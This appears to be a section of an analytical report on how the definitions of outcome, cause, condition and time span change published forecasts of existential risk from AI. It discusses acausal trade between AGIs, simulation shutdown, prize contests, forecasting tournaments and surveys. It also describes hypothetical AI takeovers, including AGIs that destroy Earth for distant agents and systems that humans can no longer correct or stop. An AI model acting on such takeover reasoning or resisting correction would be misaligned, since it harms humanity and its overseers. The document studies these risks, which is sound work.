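A simulation shutdown would be a causal effect of AGI, not an acausal one. Humans build AGI, the simulators' computer records it, and the simulators see the result and stop the program. Each step causes the next. The chain is unusual only because part of it lies outside the physics we can study, so our instruments could not detect the simulators' decision.

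An acausal effect doesn't need a causal chain. For example, two copies of a program that run in separate rooms and are given the same question will give the same answer, although neither can affect the other. Each copy can therefore predict the other's answer from its own.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) extends this idea to a very large universe, which may contain agents who reason much as we do but want different things. If I help with their goals, that is evidence that they will help with mine, so everyone could gain even though we can't communicate. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats this as a bargaining problem between agents who are uncertain about each other's values.

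### How distant choices could spare or harm humans

Suppose an AGI on Earth cares only about proving theorems and could use the whole planet for computers. Another AGI, too far away for any signal to reach, cares only about the welfare of living creatures, wherever they are. The AGI on Earth could help the distant one by leaving the Earth to humans, and the distant one could help in return by proving some theorems. An AGI that helps loses 1 unit of what it wants, and the other AGI gains 3 units of what it wants.

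The two AGIs reason alike, so the one here thinks the distant one is 80% likely to help if it helps itself, and 20% likely if it refuses. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by what it should expect given that it takes that action, while under causal decision theory it judges the action by what the action would cause. The AGI here can't change what the distant one does, so a causal reasoner uses the same probability in both rows of the table, say 50%.

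| Choice of the AGI on Earth | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Spare humans | 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 | 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 |
| Use the Earth | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

Only the evidential reasoner spares humans. The causal reasoner would refuse even if the 50% were changed, because refusing always saves it 1 unit.

The same calculation can lead an AGI to harm humans. Suppose instead that the AGI here would rather leave people alone, but the distant one wants as many planets as possible turned into computers. Helping the distant AGI then means destroying the Earth, and the evidential reasoner does it for the same expected gain of 1.4. Whether such reasoning is good for humans therefore depends on what the distant agents want, which we don't know.

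It also depends on a strong correlation. With these payoffs, helping is worthwhile only if the two probabilities differ by more than a third. If the AGI thinks its chance of being helped is 55% when it helps and 45% when it refuses, helping raises its expected reward by only 0.3 units, less than the 1 unit it gives up by helping. An AGI would also need some idea of which other AGIs exist. Turchin and colleagues suggest that an AGI might simulate the arrival of others partly to find out which kinds exist and "trade" with them in this way. If so, acausal reasoning could be one reason simulations like the one in SHUTDOWN exist.

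### Why causal decision theorists object

Causal decision theorists deny that the distant AGI's help is an effect of anything done here. They hold that the distant AGI would have acted the same way even if the AGI on Earth had made the other choice. The philosopher David Lewis used the phrase "managing the news" for choosing an action because it brings good news, when the action does nothing to cause the good outcome. For example, a person who avoids the doctor so as not to hear that she is ill does not change whether she is ill.

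People who favour evidential reasoning can reply that agents who cooperate with their copies end up richer than agents who don't. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out functional decision theory in 2017. Its defenders would say that both copies run the same decision procedure, and that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of that procedure everywhere. All of them accept that no signal travels between the two AGIs, but they disagree about what it is rational to do in that case.

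In a causal model, the two AGIs' shared way of reasoning is a common cause of their decisions. Changing one decision directly, without changing the reasoning, doesn't change the other, so neither decision causes the other.

Acausal reasoning can raise or lower the probability of familiar existential catastrophes, but it doesn't add a new one. If an AGI on Earth wipes out humanity because of a correlation with distant minds, it still has to use machines, pathogens or some other physical means here. That is TAKEOVER with an unusual motive, or DICTATOR gone wrong if somebody ordered the AGI to bargain with those minds. If an AGI might spare humans for such a reason, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks, the probability of extinction from takeover is lower. Giving acausal effects a separate share of the total risk would therefore count some deaths twice.

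### A case that combines both

Greene describes a computer scientist, Margaret, who has written a program to simulate millions of versions of her past life. The program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run simulations of her own. Greene values running the program at 1 for Margaret if she is real and at −1 if she is simulated, because running it would then end her life. Not running it is worth 0 either way.

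Once she has finished the program, her decision is evidence about whether she is the real Margaret or a copy. The real Margaret and her copies have the same reasons, so if she runs it, the real one probably ran it too, and millions of copies exist. She is then almost certainly a copy. Her expected value from running the program is therefore close to −1, so under evidential decision theory she should not run it.

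Causal decision theory gives a less stable answer. If *t* is the probability that running the program would end her life, running it is worth

(1 − *t*) × 1 + *t* × (−1) = 1 − 2*t*,

so she should run it if *t* is below one half. But the more confident she becomes that she will run it, the more likely it is that she is simulated, and the higher *t* becomes. As she becomes confident that she won't, *t* falls and running looks attractive again. Greene reports that some causal decision theorists would conclude that their theory recommends neither choice.

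A shutdown would be an ordinary causal effect of a simulated Margaret's action. The correlation is evidence of how likely she is to be simulated, but it doesn't kill anyone. Greene concludes that Margaret has strong reason not to run the program, and that if she declines for reasons the real Margaret would share, she can infer that she probably isn't simulated.

Turchin and colleagues think humanity will face a similar choice when it is close to AGI, if the AGI could run simulations and stop them once they become nested. But they note that the inference works best when the simulators are our own descendants. If many kinds of aliens run simulations, some will accept risks that we wouldn't, and we can infer little about their caution from our own.

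### Applying the tests to SHUTDOWN

Under the but-for test, SHUTDOWN is an AI catastrophe, because the simulators would have let the program run if humans had not built AGI. This result depends on why the simulators stop the program. If they had already decided to stop it in 2060 regardless, AGI would not be a cause. If they stop it because of nested simulations, AGI is a cause only if humans could not or would not have run those simulations without it.

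A definition of existential risk from AGI based on loss of control excludes a simulation shutdown. The AGI may obey every instruction, and humans may be able to switch it off until the world ends. Humans also don't lose control over the simulators, because they never had any.

Under a proximate-cause test, the simulators are responsible for a shutdown, because their decision to stop the program is the last decisive step. An automatic shutdown is harder to classify. Greene quotes the journalist John Tierney, who imagined our world ending with a message about insufficient memory on somebody's computer. If nobody outside the simulation makes a decision, the last decisive step may be whatever filled the memory, which could be the AGI's own simulations.

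Bostrom's 2002 paper is ambiguous in the same way. He names simulation shutdown as one of the few significant risks that human activity does not create, but adds that in some versions of the scenario our activity would prompt it.

### In the estimate or beside it?

The best reason to leave SHUTDOWN out of ordinary estimates is that its probability depends almost entirely on guesses. To estimate the risk if AGI arrives, a forecaster multiplies the chance that we are simulated by the chance that the simulators would stop the program because of AGI. Somebody who accepts one in three for the first and guesses 10% for the second gets about 3.3%. Somebody who puts both at 1% gets 0.01%. The first estimate is more than 300 times the second, and no experiment with AI systems could show which is closer to the truth.

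Using the larger figure would also make an estimate less useful. A government that read "13% existential risk from AGI" could not tell that better alignment, testing and security would not reduce about 3 points of it. Two forecasters who agreed about everything on Earth could still publish quite different totals because they disagreed about metaphysics.

Against this, Bostrom argued in 2002 that leaving shutdown off a list of possible extinctions would be intellectually dishonest until someone refutes the simulation argument. He is right about a list that claims to cover every way humanity might end. A forecaster who privately thinks shutdown has a 3% chance of happening but leaves it out of her published estimate of total existential risk is hiding part of her view.

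Shutdown risk might also affect some decisions. Greene holds that scientists should not run an experiment unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. If physicists had found even a 0.001% chance of disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, he argues, only extreme rewards could have justified continuing. This principle is hard to apply to AGI as a whole, because if simulators want to see AGI, shutdown risk could be a reason to build it. The principle is more persuasive against running large numbers of nested ancestor simulations, because their runaway demand for computing power would be a problem for simulators with many different motives. Avoiding such simulations would also rule out less than avoiding AGI. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad, 2023) treats whether and how to build powerful simulation technology as a research subject in its own right.

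Forecasters should therefore leave SHUTDOWN out of an estimate labelled "existential risk from AGI" and state that they have done so, even though the case passes the but-for test. Those who take it seriously can put it on a separate line, with one probability that we are simulated and another that AGI would end the simulation. Readers who reject either number can then replace it without changing the rest of the estimate.

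## How much do risk estimates depend on the definition?

In 2022 and 2023, two philanthropic organisations offered prizes for essays that changed their minds about existential risk from AI. To run the contests, they had to define the event and say how likely they thought it was. Their probabilities, like other groups' forecasts from those years, are too old to measure the present risk, but they still show how much an estimate depends on how the event is defined.

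### Two contests about loss of control

Nick Beckstead announced the first contest in September 2022 for the Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He thought that if AGI arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or drastically curtail its potential "due to loss of control of AGI". An essay that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. FTX soon went bankrupt, and Beckstead wrote that the prize money would probably never arrive.

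The 15% covers only one of the two "formidable" problems named in the Future Fund's announcement, loss of control to AI systems. The contest had no question about the other, concentration of power in the hands of whoever leads in AI. Proof that DICTATOR was almost certain would therefore not have changed the 15%, and it could not have won the largest prizes. Yet Beckstead said the contest's answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

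To define AGI, he asked readers to imagine computer programs that can do any person's job for $25 an hour or less, and counted AGI as developed once AI transforms the world as profoundly as such programs would. He didn't want anyone to measure this by economic growth alone, since a catastrophe might not show up as growth, so he added that AI which causes human extinction or drastically limits humanity's potential qualifies automatically. Read literally, this makes even the protein-design tool in PANDEMIC an AGI. The case still stays out of the 15%, because nobody loses control of the tool. FALSE ALARM is harder to exclude, because a warning system that destroys humanity by mistake might count as an AGI that people failed to control.

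The successor contest (Open Philanthropy, 2023) asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe "due to loss of control over an AGI system", again if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges' estimates ranged from about 5% to about 50%, but the announcement describes these as estimates of existential catastrophe given AGI, without specifying loss of control. A judge who gave 50% might have included dictatorships and engineered pandemics, or might have counted only loss of control.

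In reply to readers' questions in the comments, the organisers accepted an ecosystem of AGIs as a topic and said it was debatable whether a civilisation that merely fails to make good use of its opportunities has suffered an existential catastrophe. Another reader pointed out that the question gave a deadline for AGI but none for the catastrophe, and planned to count only catastrophes before the end of the century. An entrant who counted catastrophes up to 2500 would have been answering a different question.

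### Counting the catastrophes without loss of control

One entry tried to estimate what the contest question left out. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023) divides all catastrophes related to AGI into those with and without loss of control, then asks how many in each group would be unrecoverable. For loss of control, the calculation is

Given AGI by 2070, the estimated probability of an AGI-related catastrophe is 26%. If such a catastrophe occurs, the estimated probability that it involves loss of control is 35%, and if control is lost, the estimated probability that the loss is unrecoverable is 63%. The probability of a catastrophe with unrecoverable loss of control, given AGI by 2070, is therefore about 5.7% (26% × 35% × 63%).

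The other catastrophes add 26% × 65% × 35% ≈ 6%. The total is 11.7%, about twice a literal answer to the contest question.

The 26% comes from Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users. In May 2023 they gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that a global catastrophe, if one happened, would be due to an AI "failure-mode". The entrants multiplied these to get about 17%, then divided by 65%, the estimated probability that AGI arrives by 2070.

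That division works only if every AI catastrophe before 2100 happens in a world that had AGI by 2070. It excludes a disaster with narrow AI, or one with an AGI built in 2080. The causes may not match either, since an AI "failure-mode" sounds like a malfunction, but the entrants assign 65% of these catastrophes to a category they define by malice or misuse.

They divided the 26% using a tree with four branching points: how intense the competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the AI is aligned. For each of the 16 resulting kinds of world, they guessed the share of catastrophes that involve loss of control and the chance of recovery. They used single numbers throughout and say they had too little time to test them properly.

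The line between the two groups also affects the result. The entrants count Critch's production web as loss of control, along with military AI systems that escalate a conflict by mistake. But they put "value erosion", the part of Clarke's tree where ECONOMY fits, in the other group, so ECONOMY could reasonably go in either. If an analyst moved one percentage point from the other group to loss of control, the estimate for loss of control would rise from 5.7% to 6.7%, even though the analyst expected the same events. The entrants have a rule for mixed cases. If a power-seeking AGI damages public debate and a nuclear war follows, they count the war as loss of control.

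The entrants also note that their total of 11.7% is close to a Metaculus figure of 12%, but the agreement is a coincidence. The Metaculus figure is the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 95% of people by 2100, whether or not AGI arrives by 2070. Dividing it by 65%, as the entrants did with their own starting figure, gives about 18%. Their total also includes lasting dystopias, which need not kill anyone, and covers a thousand years.

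### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists, who made forecasts alone and then tried to persuade each other in teams. In a summary of the AI results, Rose Hadshar and the institute report these medians for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
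|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

Changing the outcome from catastrophe to extinction lowers the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of nearly six and the experts' by a factor of four. But the two groups still differ by a factor of eight on the extinction question, which was worded the same for everyone, so clearer definitions would not have removed that disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall, so the record so far does not show which group to believe.

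After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The later question also asked for the probability of "human extinction" without mentioning AI as the cause. The rise may be the effect of assuming AGI, as Hadshar presents it, but the change in wording could also have contributed.

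The tournament had also asked about extinction from any cause, without assuming AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts of all kinds on that question, the same as the later answers. The groups were not identical, and people who had just spent months on AI risk may have assumed that AI was the cause. Still, the whole increase could in principle come from dropping "artificial intelligence" from the question.

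The organisers also tried a second condition, replacing AGI with "transformative AI", which they defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous annual record by more than 15%. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 stayed at 1%, but the experts' fell from 6% to 3%. Only 23 experts answered, so the drop may be partly chance. Some of them may also have thought that an economic boom was a weaker sign of danger than machines that can replace every worker.

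The main tournament did not cover engineered pathogens because some funders worried about spreading dangerous information. The organisers asked about them in a later survey. Superforecasters put the chance of such a pathogen causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 0.8%, and the chance of it causing extinction at 0.01%.

A pandemic like PANDEMIC could belong under both engineered pathogens and AI. Nuclear war can overlap with AI in the same way. The question on nuclear weapons covered deaths for which the weapons were the "direct or proximate cause", including deaths in a later nuclear winter. FALSE ALARM would therefore count as a nuclear catastrophe whatever part AI played in it, and a participant who also considered it an AI catastrophe could have included it twice.

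### Concerned experts and sceptics

In the spring of 2023 the institute tried to find out why people disagree so much. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe how they brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and argument. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. To make it precise, Rosenberg and colleagues counted only

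- human extinction, or
- an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

At the end of the project, the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The team also asked for the chance that more than 60% of people would die within a five-year period before 2100, and the medians were 32% and 1%. A third question covered a broad set of harms from AI over the next thousand years: extinction, a halving of the population, or average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The groups nearly agreed on this question, at 40% and 30%.

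| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Broad set of harms within a thousand years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

The two groups disagree sharply about what will happen this century, and rewording the definition will not reconcile them on that. The last question changes the time span as well as the outcome, and the time span seems to matter a great deal. The sceptics spread their probability fairly evenly over the thousand years, while the concerned group put most of theirs before 2100. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

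### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt objected to the strict definition in the comments on the study. He estimated that it covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expects from AI takeover. He thinks that in a typical takeover the economy would grow enormously and the AI systems would let some humans live, so neither output nor population would collapse.

One of Greenblatt's examples is a violent takeover that kills billions of people and leaves the survivors perhaps a billionth of the world's resources. That share could still support a vast human population if the AI systems go on to settle space. In another example, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything without killing anyone. Greenblatt recognises that people may disagree about how bad the peaceful version is, but he counts both because humanity has lost control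 of its long-run future.

The objection would greatly change how his views appear in such a study. Suppose someone who shares his views puts 20% on an existential takeover by 2100. Her answer to the strict question would be 5%, so she would look a quarter as worried as the median concerned participant, even if both expected much the same future.

Josh Rosenberg replied that the team had wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's, which includes permanent dystopia. After several interviews with experts, they still had no satisfactory way to decide whether such an outcome had occurred. Their concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk, and the concerned group's high answers suggest that they did for those participants. The team had tried to capture takeover with the question about AI displacing humans. Rosenberg admitted that this question was highly imperfect,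 because it also covers a future in which people freely choose to rely on good AI advisers.

A forecast needs a question that someone can resolve, but this one precisely describes an event that Greenblatt considers untypical. He suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. That is closer to what worries him, but it needs another clause to exclude successors that people deliberately chose and would still endorse.

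### One person, several numbers

Differences between groups always mix wording with opinion. Paul Christiano published a list in April 2023 that avoids this problem, because all the estimates are his own. In *My views on "doom"*, he gave

- a 22% probability of an AI takeover;
- a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, made up of 11% from takeover and 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars;
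- a 46% probability that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years.

The 46% consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without takeover, and 15% for other ways of going wrong, such as a permanent dystopia. A journalist could therefore have accurately reported Christiano's "probability of doom" as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%. He warned that his numbers shift from day to day and that readers shouldn't take the second digit seriously, but that doesn't explain a fourfold range in a single list.

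Christiano considers a takeover that kills most humans only half as likely as a takeover of any kind. This supports Greenblatt's point that counting deaths can miss much of what people mean by takeover.

### When wording changes the answer but not the event

Surveys can test wording more directly by giving different questions to random groups. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted for the research group AI Impacts. The survey used this method to ask about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in three ways.

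| Cause and time span in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second event is a special case of the first, because if humanity's failure to control advanced AI causes extinction, then advances in AI have caused extinction. The second event therefore cannot be more likely than the first, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Mentioning control probably made respondents think of a specific, frightening story. The 100-year limit also narrows the event, but it did not change the median and lowered the mean only slightly.

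The same survey found an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI will match people. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but when the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The difference matters for an estimate that begins "if AGI arrives by 2070", because that condition is likely under the task wording and unlikely under the occupation wording.

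The format of the answer can also affect the estimate. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, some people gave the chance of extinction as a percentage and others gave it as odds, such as "1 in 1,000". A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the estimates given as odds were about a million times lower. A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, because experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The commenter replied that the effect could be a thousand times weaker and still be huge. Nobody had tested it on experts or superforecasters.

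Even people who understand a question perfectly may anchor on the numbers it brings to mind, so clear definitions can't prevent this problem. Researchers can at least detect it by asking two versions of the question and publishing both results.

### Four sources of difference

Published estimates differ in which outcomes and causes they include, what conditions they assume, and what period they cover. The table separates these differences as far as the figures allow.

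| What changes | Whose estimate | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | the sceptics of 2023, by 2100 | 0.12% for extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 1% for the death of over 60% of people |
| Cause | Christiano, most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI | 11% from takeover | 20% from any cause linked to AI or the rapid change it brings |
| Condition | Beckstead, existential catastrophe through loss of control | 15% if AGI arrives by 2070 | about 5.8% that AGI arrives by 2070 and this follows |
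| Time span | superforecasters, extinction given AGI by 2070 | 1% by 2100 | 3% by 2200 |

Hadshar converted Beckstead's estimates into the 5.8%. Beckstead gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and 60% by 2100. If the probability rises in a straight line between those years, it reaches about 39% in 2070, and 39% × 15% ≈ 5.8%. This figure leaves out catastrophes from any AGI that arrives after 2070, so it isn't Beckstead's total estimate of the risk.

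Each of these changes raises or lowers an estimate by a factor of two to eight, and several together can change it far more. The sceptics' estimate rose 250-fold, from 0.12% to 30%, when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader outcome over a longer period.

### Comparing estimates

Hadshar's summary sets the tournament's results beside other published forecasts, and its footnotes say that the definitions differ. The differences are large. Next to the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe stands about 14% from Carlsmith. It is the product of four of his premises,

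0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%,

and the event is that AI systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage. The superforecasters were estimating the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. Covid-19 did well over $1 trillion of damage and killed far less than 1% of people, so the first event could easily happen without the second.

For extinction, the same summary compares the superforecasters' 0.38% with Beckstead's 5.8% for the Future Fund, a 15-fold difference. Some of the gap is real disagreement, but the definitions also differ. Beckstead's figure is larger partly because it includes futures in which humans survive with little of their potential, and because it has no end date for the catastrophe, while the tournament's stops in 2100. The tournament's figure also includes extinction that AI causes without loss of control, which narrows the gap.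 Nobody can work out how much of the gap would remain under a shared definition without asking the same people both questions.

When only the published numbers are available, comparing ratios between risks within one study is better than comparing totals from different studies. Ord and the superforecasters both think AI is more likely than nuclear war to end humanity, although they define the outcome differently and use different end dates. They can agree on this even if their overall estimates are too high or too low.

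### Adding estimates

Adding needs even more care. The tournament's superforecasters gave these medians for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Their answer for all causes together | 9.05% | 1% |

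For extinction, the median estimates for the separate causes add up to less than half of the median estimate for the total. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the organisers asked about the total separately and it includes dangers that had no question of their own. The medians also need not sum to the median total, because the person with the middle estimate may differ from question to question.

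Overlap between causes, by contrast, makes the sum too high because some risk is counted twice. Natural causes can be added without this problem. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* notes that the question about non-human causes explicitly excluded pathogens. No such exclusion separates AI from engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons. A sum can therefore contain both gaps and double counting, and a plausible total doesn't show that either is small.

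Rosenberg and colleagues avoided the problem in their survey of harms over a thousand years by wording the outcomes so that no two could both happen. Each respondent's answers could then be added together without counting any future twice. The questions are more complicated, but this is the only safe way to combine separate estimates into a total.

### Dividing money between AI safety and biosecurity

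Funders use these numbers, so the definitions can move money. Imagine a foundation that divides its budget between AI and engineered pathogens in proportion to the superforecasters' estimates. If it uses the figures for catastrophe, biosecurity gets

0.8 / (0.8 + 2.13) ≈ 27%.

With the figures for extinction, it gets

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.38) ≈ 2.6%.

Estimates from the same forecasters in the same year support budgets that differ tenfold, depending on the definition of risk. The foundation first has to decide for itself whether it wants to prevent hundreds of millions of deaths or human extinction.

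Dividing money in proportion to risk is a poor rule because it ignores how much risk the next dollar would remove. The tournament's participants seem to have understood this. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one, but they gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 extra researchers. Hadshar suggests that they thought work on AI risk was underfunded. When they imagined a world with no existing efforts and $50 billion to spend, their final answers put nuclear risk first.

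A pathway shared by AI and biosecurity can mislead even a foundation that compares grants by their effect per dollar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that loss of control contributes 5 points of existential risk, pandemics made with AI 1 point, and other engineered pandemics 1 point. A grant for alignment research would remove a twentieth of the first risk, or 0.25 points. The same money spent on screening DNA orders would remove a fifth of each pandemic risk, or 0.4 points in total, so screening is the better grant. But if the foundation classifies AI-made pandemics as an AI risk, its biosecurity staff may count only the 0.2 points that screening removes from other engineered pandemics, and the foundation would then fund alignment instead.

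The entry on catastrophes without loss of control gives a practical reason for this kind of accounting. Its two totals were almost equal, so the entrants urged Open Philanthropy to look beyond misaligned AI, especially at nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely. A commenter answered that Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme already did a good deal of work on AI. The entrants had searched Open Philanthropy's grant database and found no such work, apparently because the grants were listed under biological risk in general.

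The same commenter thought that the usual defences against pandemics would also work against one made with AI. The entrants replied that AI might produce very unusual pathogens. This disagreement directly affects where the money should go, and it would remain even if everyone agreed to call such a pandemic an AI risk.

### What a question should state

A forecaster can give a useful answer only if the question settles the following points.

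- *Outcome.* How many people must die, or what must humans lose control of, and for how long? "Existential catastrophe" alone leaves Greenblatt's survivors in doubt.
- *Systems.* Does any AI count, or only AGI? If only AGI, the question needs a definition that doesn't turn every lethal system into one.
- *Cause.* Which test applies, but-for or proximate cause? A but-for question also needs a stated baseline. Does misuse count?
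- *Mixed cases.* Does a pandemic made with AI count under AI, under biology or under both?
- *Condition.* Does the estimate assume that AGI has arrived, and by when? Since people already dispute whether it exists, the question must also say who decides.
- *Time span.* By what date must the catastrophe happen? This is separate from the deadline for AGI.
- *Form of the answer.* Should people give percentages or odds, and which examples will they see first?
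- *Resolution.* Who will judge whether the event has happened? *Long list of AI questions* proposes a "resolution council" for questions that no simple measurement can settle.

The last of these could help with the difficulty that Rosenberg described, because a council could judge a loss of control that figures for output and population would miss. A question about TAKEOVER might then read:

> Suppose that by the end of 2040 a named council has found that AI can do nearly all economically valuable tasks at human cost or less. What is the probability, in percent, that by the end of 2100 AI systems that no human group can correct or stop will control most of the world's resources, and that humans will have no realistic way to regain control? This includes takeovers in which the systems use pathogens or nuclear weapons. It excludes systems that still obey a person or a government, and successors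 that humans freely chose and would still endorse.

This wording is much longer than "What is your probability of doom?", and the council still has to decide what counts as a realistic way to regain control. But two people who answer 10% will be talking about nearly the same event.
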